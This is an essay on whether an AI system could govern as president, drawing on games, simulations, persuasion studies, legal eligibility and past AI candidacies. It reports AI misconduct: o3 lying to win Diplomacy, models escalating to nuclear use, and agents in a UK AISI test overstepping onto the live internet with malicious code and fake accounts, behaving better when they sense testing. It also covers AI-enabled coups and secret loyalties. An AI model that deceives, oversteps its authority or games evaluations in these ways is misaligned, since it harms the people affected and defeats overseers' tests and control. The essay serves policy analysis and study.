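In 2025 the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers make private promises and then reveal their moves together. OpenAI's o3 model won most often, largely by lying. In one game it helped persuade Claude Opus 4 to change sides by offering a four-way draw, which the rules don't allow, then betrayed Opus 4 and won. Opus 4 mostly kept its word. Citizens want a president whom foreign governments can't fool, but an AI that deceives other governments as readily as o3 deceived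 its opponents might also deceive its own citizens.

Even a superhuman system can have weaknesses that a much weaker opponent can exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, and by 2023 it was winning more than 97 percent of their games. Amateurs could beat the new program, but it beat KataGo by luring it into letting a large group of stones be surrounded, a danger KataGo failed to detect. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned the method and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Human leaders also have blind spots, but these differ from leader to leader. If a rival state obtained a copy of an AI president, it could practise against the copy until it found a trick that always worked.

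Researchers have also put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran games in which eight invented nations, all controlled by the same model, interacted for two simulated weeks. All five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who played in teams through a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and their simulated discussions lacked real disagreement. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made little difference to the players' decisions.

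For "AI Arms and Influence" (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, even when losing badly. The models played intelligently, considering their opponents' credibility and sometimes signalling one thing and doing another. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it knew a deadline was close.

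People in such games have usually been more careful. Reid Pauly studied the records of American political-military games from 1958 to 1972 (*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, 2018) and found that officials and strategists were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The comparison isn't exact, because Payne's rules listed nuclear strikes among the models' options every turn, and a model may act less cautiously in a game than it would in a real crisis. AI systems have also improved greatly since these experiments. Until somebody repeats the experiments with current models and human teams under identical rules, the results are a reason not to give an AI the nuclear codes, but they are weak evidence about anything else.

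Luck also helped people avoid disaster in the Cuban Missile Crisis, which Van der Wal cites as an example of humans settling a dangerous dispute. In October 1962 most of John F. Kennedy's advisers first leaned towards an air strike, but he chose a blockade. Neither he nor they knew that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear warheads. An AI president would have had the same incomplete reports.

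### Go, moles and Iraq

Davis's evidence came from a board game, a medical test and a war. Both players in Go can see the whole board, so Davis was wrong to describe it as a game in which the machine had to act on incomplete information. The rules never change, the game always has a winner, and Google's program could play millions of practice games against itself before it faced a champion. A president has none of these advantages, though games that look more like government still have some of them. In "Vox Deorum" (2025), John Chen and colleagues had language models set strategy for civilisations in 2,327 games of *Civilization V*, and the models were competitive with the game's built-in opponents. But *Civilization* has a fixed list of ways to win, and it has no citizens who disagree about which one to pursue.

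Diagnosis is closer to real life, because the answer isn't in a rulebook. In the study behind Davis's melanoma example, researchers trained a network on 129,450 images and compared it with 21 dermatologists on cases that a biopsy had settled. The biopsies make the comparison persuasive and also allow researchers to catch bad reasoning. Some of the same researchers later found that their network was more likely to call a mole cancerous if the photograph had a ruler in it, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. An AI president could pick up similar habits from past policies, and a government would often have no test as conclusive as a biopsy to reveal them. If a country raises interest rates and goes into recession, economists can argue for decades about whether the rates caused it.

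Iraq is the only one of the three examples that is about government. Davis's imaginary AI would have read the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction along with older reports on Saddam Hussein, but the weapons intelligence was wrong. US agencies reported in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. An AI that took these reports at face value would have become more confident in a false conclusion by reading more of them faster. About a hundred of the reports on biological weapons came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let the Americans interview and who later admitted lying. A system that counted each of his reports as a separate witness would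 have had almost no doubt that Iraq had biological weapons.

A better system might have noticed what was missing. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and searched site after site without finding the weapons. Suppose an AI began 90 percent sure that the weapons existed, and assumed that each search had a one-in-five chance of finding them if they did. After ten empty searches, it should be only 49 percent sure:

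0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.49

If the machine assumed that each search had only a one-in-fifty chance of finding weapons, because Iraq hid things so well, it should still be 88 percent sure. The argument in early 2003 was largely about that assumption. American officials said, correctly, that Saddam had fooled inspectors before. The machine would have needed a good estimate of how well he could hide weapons, but its files came from agencies that had already overestimated this.

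Davis is more convincing when he predicts that the AI would have found an invasion "unlikely to spread democracy". Even if it had accepted the claims about Iraq's weapons, an AI could have opposed the war without any secret intelligence, because countries rarely become stable democracies after a foreign army overthrows their government. In January 2003 the US intelligence agencies warned that building a democracy in Iraq would be long, difficult and probably turbulent. The president's advisers were right about this, and he invaded anyway. So the war is better evidence for Davis's claim that leaders ignore good advice than for his claim that they can't process enough information. Whether an AI president would have listened depends on how much weight its developers had told it to give to Iraqi democracy compared with removing Saddam.

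Asking a current model doesn't help test Davis's claim, because its training data includes how the war turned out. A researcher could instead train a model only on text from before March 2003. Small models of this kind exist for earlier periods, including some from the University of Zurich trained only on text written up to 1913. A capable model with the 2003 cutoff and access to the intelligence files would test the claim much better than anything tried so far.

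### Something that has never happened before

Robert Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University in Texas, thinks no amount of training would prepare an AI to be president. In *No to an AI President* (2024), he argues that an AI can react only to situations like those it has already met, but presidents have to deal with new ones, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Covid pandemic. He says an AI given the history of warfare up to 218 BC would never have advised Hannibal to take elephants across the Alps. He would allow AI to advise a president but never to be in charge.

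Progress in the two years since then has weakened this argument. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the aim. It is close to a direct test of what Marks said AI couldn't do. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the best models scored under 1 percent. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra was finishing levels in no more moves than people needed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. De Neufville changed his mind about AI forecasters partly because language models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in the training data.

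Marks also relies on the Lovelace test, which a machine passes only if it produces something its programmers didn't intend and can't explain. Language models do this constantly. Nobody at OpenAI intended o3 to cheat at writing faster programs, and developers can't fully explain most of what their models write. Marks could reasonably answer that this is too easy a way to pass and that he meant real originality, but then the test would no longer show that machines can't be original.

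A weaker version of his objection still holds. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can experiment, but a president in a new kind of crisis may get only one attempt. Current systems are also uneven, so it is hard to predict where they will fail. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Claude Fable 5.2 often works at the level of a human expert, and he saw real creativity in a video it made from one short request. He also finds that it still falls well behind people in some areas, and that these weaknesses are harder to describe than the simple errors of older models. A government could plan around the weaknesses it knew about, but it might discover others during an emergency, when it was too late.

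### What a fair test would look like

Nobody has compared an AI with a sitting government on the government's own decisions. Companies have little reason to pay for such a comparison. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), for example, tests AI on the work where AI developers expect the most revenue, and deliberately leaves out government.

A cabinet office could run such a comparison quite cheaply. Before each meeting, an AI would receive the same papers as the ministers and record its choice, its reasons and its forecasts for every option. An independent body would keep these records sealed so that ministers couldn't copy them. The developers would have to freeze the model during the test, or they could improve it with hindsight. Both sides would work towards aims that the government had already published, since otherwise the judges might just favour the side they agreed with politically.

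Scoring the forecasts would be straightforward, at least for the option the government chose. To find out whether the AI's choice was better, the government would have to try both. It could do this with many ordinary policies, such as job-training schemes or the rules for hospital waiting lists, by drawing lots to decide which districts got the minister's version and which got the AI's. If the AI's version were really better 60 percent of the time, the test would need nearly 200 disagreements to have an 80 percent chance of showing it at the usual standard of statistical significance. A government might test that many small policies in a few years, but it will never face enough wars for such a test. For wars and other crises, it would have to use exercises, with human teams and AI systems playing under the same rules and a third team paid to deceive them both.

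The test should also compare the AI with a simple rule, such as "change nothing", and with ministers who have the AI's advice. Tetlock's experts looked much worse once he had compared them with simple rules. If the advised ministers did as well as the AI alone, its judgment would be no reason to give it the office. If they did worse, as people often do when they overrule a more accurate machine, Davis would have the evidence he lacked in 2017.

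The United Arab Emirates could begin testing this with its existing Cabinet AI Advisor, which makes recommendations on real proposals. Ministers presumably reject some of them. If the government published each recommendation after five years, along with what ministers decided and what happened, outsiders could start counting how often the AI's judgment was better than the ministers'.

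## Who would control an AI ruler, and could it be removed?

An AI president would run on a model that a company trained, under instructions that somebody wrote, in data centres that somebody operates. Any of these people, or an intruder, could change what the government does without winning a vote. People can bribe, threaten or deceive a human president, but they can't directly edit the president's mind. An AI president might also act in ways that none of the people who built or run it intended.

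### The company that trains it

Two American court rulings have already dealt with a developer's control over its model. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Anthropic, Claude's developer, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

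In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that the company's restrictions could endanger military operations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the opinion noted more than one case in which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full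 appeals court.

The courts disagreed about the government's motive, but the concern about influence applies whichever court was right. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's programme, criticised the August ruling for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). If a company's limits on one military tool are a security risk, its limits on the commander-in-chief would be a much bigger one. The appeals court also said that the president and the defence secretary are responsible for balancing such risks. An AI president would therefore be judging how far to trust the company that supplied it.

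A state could respond by demanding a model that obeys all its orders. But citizens would then lose the protection of a model that refuses to help a bad government spy on the whole population, and whoever controlled the machine would have the obedient administration that Rozenshtein feared. It would be safer for a legislature to write the model's limits into law and for courts to settle disputes about them, so that neither the company nor the executive could change them alone. Inspectors would still need access to the training process to confirm that the company had built what the law required.

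Courts may be a weak check in wartime. Earlier in the Anthropic case, the appeals court said it would not lightly override the Pentagon's security judgments during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If judges deferred to an AI president in the same way, they would be least likely to intervene during a war, when its decisions would be most dangerous.

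### Whoever writes its instructions

Changing a model's instructions is much quicker than retraining it, and far fewer people need to know. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them, but Grok praised Hitler two months later.

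If an AI president's instructions were published, journalists could see whether it had orders to favour a region or protect a company, and the opposition could object before the orders did much harm. Some instructions would have to stay secret, such as how much to concede in a trade negotiation. A committee of the legislature could read those, as some committees now oversee intelligence agencies.

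Publishing instructions also doesn't reveal what the model learned in training, so outsiders have to test how it behaves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) suggest that independent auditors give a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political. Auditors of an AI president could send it the same benefit claims and planning applications every month. They would probably notice a general bias towards one party, but they could easily miss an instruction that applied to a single rare decision.

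### Operators and intruders

Whoever runs the data centre could switch the president off, replace it with another version or control what information reaches it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports a similar complaint by the Pentagon, that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time". A state could own the computers, but then the officials in charge of them would have the same power. Dividing the work between several sites run by different institutions would at least stop any single group of technicians from replacing the president overnight.

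An intruder could gain more from breaking into an AI president than from recruiting a spy in one ministry, because a change to the model could affect every decision in every ministry at once. Engineers can detect such a change by computing a short "fingerprint" of the model, which changes if anyone alters even one of its billions of numbers, and comparing it with the fingerprint of the approved version. If the two match, nobody has altered the model since its approval, but the approved version may still have been unsound. The check also can't detect an intruder who feeds the model false reports without altering it.

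The intruder may also be an AI system. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* links to accounts of an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for many developers. A government would need to keep a clean copy of its model offline and have people ready to govern while engineers restored the model.

### Coups with fewer plotters

Seizing a government by force has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. Suppose a plot needs 50 people and each has a 95 percent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance is about 86 percent.

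Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection even in established democracies. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, planning and hacking. Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest plotters, and gives three ways in which AI could help them:

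- The people in charge could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, instead of to the law.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system, which others would find hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

An AI president would make it easier to seize power, because a single system would already direct the whole executive. Plotters could take control by changing whom the president obeyed, without having to defeat it. The public might not notice, since the same president would still be giving the orders.

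Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside groups. They also want governments to supervise the companies more closely, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Sharing is perhaps the most useful of these measures for an AI presidency, because a legislature with equally capable systems could check what the executive was doing. But it also creates more copies that someone could steal. Audits are difficult because nobody can yet detect a loyalty by examining the billions of numbers inside a model, and a model with a secret loyalty might behave perfectly until it had an important chance to act on it.

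The argument is a forecast, and the 95 percent in the example is only an illustration. Real plotters also persuade and frighten one another, so their decisions aren't independent. But the forecast could come true even if the AI had no bad aims of its own, as long as it perfectly obeyed the wrong person.

### The system itself

The system could also exceed its authority without anyone plotting it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

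In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer did not accept it, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The test conditions were unusually permissive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the test ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) notes that the institute accepted that its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a released model would overstep. But an AI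 president would have far more than internet access, because its job would be to act on real people.

The institute then replayed the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), such failures matter beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. A president that could state a limit correctly and then break it would pass many of the tests that voters or legislators might set, such as asking it what it would never do.

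Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A government could reasonably hope for further progress if training was the cause, but if the models behaved better because they recognized the test, good results before an election would be weaker evidence of how the system would behave in office.

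In July, supervision by people outside the system worked. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That was quick for a software test, but an AI president with direct command of the armed forces could do irreversible damage in less time. To get the same protection, a government would have to require human consent before the AI's military orders took effect.

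### Whether voters could still remove it

Elections remove a ruler only if voters can make up their own minds, and an AI president might be very good at persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare in advance. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

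The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers held it to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up. But the AI's effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

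All these people had agreed to discuss the subject. Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that raised its arguments only when the topic arose naturally. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The experiment included 3,160 people. Those assigned the covert chatbot shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no vote, too little to distinguish from zero, though a finer scale showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted others by 21 points. Four in ten of the people assigned the covert chatbot never encountered its argument, because the subject didn't come up.

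Suppose 48 percent of voters support an AI president just before an election. Covertly persuading the whole electorate at the rate in the experiment would raise that to 49 percent, which is too little to win. But if the AI had one open conversation each with a tenth of voters, and these were as effective as in the experiment, its support would rise by 2.1 points to 50.1 percent, and it would win. This probably overstates the danger, because few Americans have firm views on basic income, while most voters would have a settled opinion of their president.

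People who used the covertly persuasive chatbot in the experiment were more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. A company would lose customers that way, but an AI president would keep its users because citizens can't switch to another government for public services. If it handled every passport and benefit claim, it would also have many opportunities to promote its own record.

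The opposition could use AI too, which might cancel out much of the effect. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that some companies' models are more persuasive than others, so the sides might not be equal. Even if both sides had the same model, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier could gain power by deciding which positions the model would argue for, so the developer of an AI president shouldn't also supply the AI used to campaign against it.

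In light of the experiments, a legislature could forbid the president to discuss the election through public services, and limit its campaign messages to the length and speed of a human's. Auditors could check compliance with both rules fairly easily. An independent body would also have to run the count, and the police and army would have to obey the winner without waiting for the loser's permission.

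### Removal without anywhere to go

People could keep all these rights and still be unable to use them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control of their societies without a coup or a power-seeking AI. Like Ball, they think states serve people partly because states need them. They compare a state that lives on the output of AI to "rentier" states, which live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

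They also explain how each loss makes the next more likely. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, which leaves people with less money and less political influence. The state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Voting might continue while politicians increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. A country that refused to go along could fall behind its rivals.

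Dependence on an AI ruler would also weaken honest elections as a check, because voters could have good reason to keep an AI that governs much worse than humans would. Suppose that human government would be worth 100 units a year to citizens, and that they would lose 30 units once by switching back to it. Spread over a four-year term, that loss is 7.5 units a year, so voters who look ahead over the term should remove the AI if its government is worth less than 92.5 units a year. After decades of AI rule, with few trained officials left and systems that no human understands, they might lose 200 units by switching, or 50 a year. They should then keep the AI unless its government is worth less than 50 units a year.

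Dependence may not lead to powerlessness. Norway gets part of its income from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. However, both examples rely on officials, judges and police to enforce election results, and they are among the people AI would replace. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair objection to a forecast about the world in general, but it carries less weight here because any country with an AI president would already have highly capable AI.

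The Pentagon dispute is a small example of dependence. Axios reported that in May 2026, while government lawyers were defending the designation of Anthropic as a security risk, the administration was trying to work out how to use Mythos, the company's most powerful model, against cyber threats. If a government finds it hard to do without one supplier's model, removing an AI president would be much harder.

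### Terms, vetoes and rival machines

Fixed terms are the most familiar safeguard, but it isn't clear what a term limit should apply to when the president is an AI. A two-term limit would have to cover the developer as well as the model, or a company could retrain its model slightly and enter it again under a new name. The AI's authority should also expire automatically unless the legislature renews it, because otherwise the AI would stay in office if the legislature did nothing.

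A human veto can preserve human control even where it makes decisions slightly worse. It would make sense to limit the veto to a few matters, such as the use of force, election law, and changes to the AI's own training or instructions. Deciding who holds it is harder, because one person with a veto over everything important would be an obvious target for threats. The power to suspend the AI could instead be shared among five institutions, with any three able to use it. A plotter would then have to win over three institutions either to suspend the AI wrongly or to keep it running wrongly. A single corrupt official could paralyse the state if one institution were enough to suspend the AI, or protect the AI if all five had to agree.

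Somebody also has to be in charge while an AI ruler is suspended. Katsas's worry about a model shutting down during a military operation applies equally to an authorized shutdown. A deputy would need the authority and information to take over immediately.

That deputy could be a second AI from another company. Rival AIs could check each other's decisions, and having them would make it easier for voters to dismiss any particular one. If each of two systems had a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be only 0.25 percent. But if the flaws had a common cause, that chance could be nearly 5 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues found problems similar to those of Mythos 5, though less prominent, in models from other providers, so a government couldn't assume the lower figure. Having rival AIs also wouldn't help voters who wanted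 to stop being governed by machines altogether, since those voters could only replace one AI with another.

Those voters would need a human government ready to take over. A country could give its elected ministers and their officials practice by having them run everything for, say, one month a year, with the AI switched off. Kulveit and colleagues warn that measures to limit AI's influence usually give up some of its benefits, and that the temptation to get round these measures grows with the benefits lost. The month of human government would bring slower and worse decisions, so it would be easy to cut from a budget, especially if the AI had governed well for the other eleven.

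## Whether an AI may hold office, and what happened when some tried

An AI could become president only if the law allowed it to hold office. The people who wrote today's constitutions assumed that officeholders would be human, and mostly saw no need to say so. Lawyers can therefore argue about whether a machine might qualify, and since 2017 several people have tried to get one onto a ballot or into a cabinet.

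### The American requirements

Article II of the US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, to be at least 35 years old, and to have lived in the United States for 14 years. The clause opens with the words "no person except a natural born Citizen" (quoted in Dean, 2005), so a president must also be a person.

David Atkinson (2020), in *AI for President?*, argues that an AI could meet all of these conditions. He illustrates the argument with an invented newspaper story about President Ibm Letni, a machine that a technology company built in Mountain View, California. Letni first ran as a third-party candidate and won by the slimmest of margins. When the story opens, it is about to give its 29th State of the Union address, because Congress and the states have relaxed the two-term limit to let it carry on. Atkinson's argument has four steps:

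1. A sufficiently advanced AI could become a full legal person, with the rights and duties that go with that status.
2. Such a person could be a natural-born citizen.
3. It could also be 35 years old and have lived in the country for 14 years.
4. It could therefore be president, unless Americans changed the Constitution to prevent it.

The first step has some support in existing law, which already recognises persons that aren't human. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and a legislature could give an AI system the same abilities. But a company has only some of the rights of a human being, and it can't stand for office. The Supreme Court decided in 1869 that a company isn't a citizen under the clause that gives citizens of one state equal rights in the others. Atkinson needs full personhood, which no company has. Judges who follow the Constitution's original meaning would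 add that its drafters meant a human being when they wrote that a "person" could be president, and Congress can't change that meaning with an ordinary law.

In the story, Letni's supporters ask whether denying it citizenship would turn something as intelligent as a human into property, or even a slave. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, that is a good reason to protect them, but they can be protected without being eligible for the presidency. More than 20 million naturalised Americans are full legal persons and citizens, and none can be president.

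The second step is the weakest. The Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to persons "born or naturalized in the United States", and a machine is not born. Congress could perhaps naturalise an AI by law, but the AI would still be ineligible for the presidency, as is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was born in Austria and naturalised before he became governor of California. To make Letni eligible, Congress would have to declare it a citizen from the moment of its creation, and the courts would have to accept that this made it "natural born".

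Lawyers disagree about what "natural born citizen" means even when the candidate is human. *Reflections on the “Natural Born Citizen” Clause* lists several candidates whose eligibility people questioned. Barry Goldwater was born in Arizona before it was a state, George Romney in Mexico, and John McCain in the Panama Canal Zone. A New Jersey judge rejected a challenge to the eligibility of Ted Cruz, who was born in Canada to an American mother, but called the meaning of the phrase "a very legitimate subject of legal and historical debate".

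Scholars disagree about whether the phrase "natural born citizen" originally included children born abroad to an American parent. In two 2015 articles in *Related Citations*, Georgetown Law's reading list on the clause, Neal Katyal and Paul Clement concluded from British law and early acts of Congress that it did, while Mary Brigid McManamon concluded that early Americans would not generally have thought so.

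Letni's lawyers would prefer the broader reading, because it lets an act of Congress make a person natural born. But both readings come from old rules about where a child was born and who its parents were. To apply either one to a machine, a court would have to decide whether the machine was born when its training began, when its training ended or when it was first released. If parentage mattered, the court would also have to decide who the parents were, and many of the people who build AI systems in California are foreign citizens.

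Atkinson's story treats age and residence as easy requirements to meet, since thousands of documents show that Letni is at least 35. Both would be harder for today's AI systems, because developers replace them every few months. If each newly trained model counts as a new candidate, none may stay in use long enough to reach 35. If a model instead inherits the age of its product line, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, will be old enough in November 2057, though by then it may share only its name with the original. Residence is less of a problem because, although a model can run in several countries at once, its owner could keep one copy in an American data centre for 14 years.

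In the story, voters settle the argument by electing Letni, but winning an election would not make an ineligible candidate eligible. Under the Twentieth Amendment, if a president-elect fails to qualify, the vice-president-elect acts as president until a president qualifies, so the machine's human running mate might take over. State officials would probably stop the campaign long before that. In 2012 Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, upheld Colorado's decision to keep a naturalised citizen off its presidential ballot. The Supreme Court has never ruled that a presidential candidate was ineligible, so nobody knows how it would approach the question.

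Atkinson thinks the legal question could become relevant by the end of this century, but he doesn't recommend electing an AI. He thinks people who never want an AI president should amend the Constitution to limit the office to humans with biological brains. Supporters probably need an amendment more than opponents do, because the "natural born" requirement is a problem for an AI candidate.

All these rules concern who holds office, so they wouldn't stop an eligible human from winning the presidency and signing whatever an AI recommended. Rozenshtein, who warned that AI could give a president control over the whole bureaucracy, also argues that the methods he describes build on powers presidents already have and fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine.

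### Laws that rule out AI persons

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 blocked Atkinson's first step under state law by denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. The legislators seem to have worried mainly about campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and lakes, and to have added AI as a precaution.

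In 2025, Ohio legislators introduced a bill that would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from marrying or serving as company officers or directors.

A state can't decide what "person" means in the federal Constitution, so none of these laws would settle whether an AI could be president. They would matter more for a governor or a mayor, though a state can usually exclude a machine more simply because it requires candidates to be registered voters.

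Albania's government announced an AI minister even though an AI system does not meet the constitutional requirements for the post. Those requirements are much looser than the American ones for a president. Anyone who could sit in parliament can be a minister, which TechBriefly (2025) summarises as being a mentally competent citizen aged at least 18. Unlike an American president, a minister doesn't have to be a natural-born citizen or to have lived in the country for 14 years. An AI system would still fail because it is not a citizen and today's systems are far younger than 18.

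### Machines on the ballot

Before that, people in six countries had tried to offer voters an AI candidate, or something like one.

| AI | Election | Person or group behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alisa | Russian presidency, 2018 | Evgeny Rodionov, a YouTuber | Not on the ballot |
| SAM | New Zealand parliament, planned for 2020 | Nick Gerritsen, an entrepreneur | Did not stand |
| "AI mayor" | Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda, the candidate | 4,013 votes, third of three |
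| Leader Lars | Danish parliament, 2022 | The artists' group Computer Lars and the MindFuture Foundation | Not on the ballot |
| AI Steve | British parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | Steve Endacott, a businessman | 179 votes, last place |
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller, a local resident | 327 votes in the primary, eliminated |

In 2017, a year after the Watson campaign in the United States, Rodionov organised a petition to put Alisa, a voice assistant made by the Russian internet company Yandex, on Russia's presidential ballot. He claimed on his website that AI was "running for president", but AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* found no indication that he tried to submit the candidacy. It would have failed anyway, because Russia required a president to be a citizen of at least 35 who had lived there for ten years, and Alisa had been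 on the market for a few months. An independent candidate also had to collect 300,000 signatures. The campaign used Yandex's product and its name, but Alisa made no political decisions.

Gerritsen launched SAM, a chatbot built for politics, in November 2017. It answered questions through Facebook Messenger on subjects such as climate change and education, and asked people for their views. He hoped it would be ready for the 2020 general election. Only citizens who are registered voters can stand for parliament in New Zealand, so SAM could have taken part only through a human candidate who promised to follow it. No candidate stood on its behalf, and SAM never did more than discuss policy.

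Matsuda solved the legal problem by standing himself. His posters in Tama, a city in western Tokyo, showed a silver robot with a woman's features instead of his own face, and he promised that AI would study the city's data and the proposals that came before it, free of personal interests. Two former executives, from SoftBank and from Google's Japanese business, supported him. News stories described a robot running for mayor, but officials treated Matsuda as an ordinary candidate because he met the requirements that Japanese mayors be citizens and at least 25. If he had won, he would have been the mayor, and he could have ignored the AI whenever he liked.

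The Danish artists behind the Synthetic Party went further in letting a machine write the policies. They trained a chatbot, Leader Lars, on the texts of fringe parties going back to 1970, and aimed the party at the roughly one in five Danes who don't vote. The public could question the chatbot on Discord, a messaging service, and its answers became the party's positions. One was a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average Danish wage. Humans would have had to fill any seats the party won. It needed 20,182 signatures to stand in the parliamentary election of November 2022, but had only about a dozen a few weeks beforehand.

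Endacott's campaign in Brighton was closer to Joshua Davis's idea of an AI that follows the public's views on each issue. It used software from Neural Voice, a company Endacott chaired, and worked in three stages:

1. Voters talked to AI Steve, an AI version of Endacott that could hold many conversations at once, and suggested policies.
2. A panel of local people, whom he called validators, scored the suggestions.
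3. Endacott promised to vote in Parliament for whatever the panel supported.

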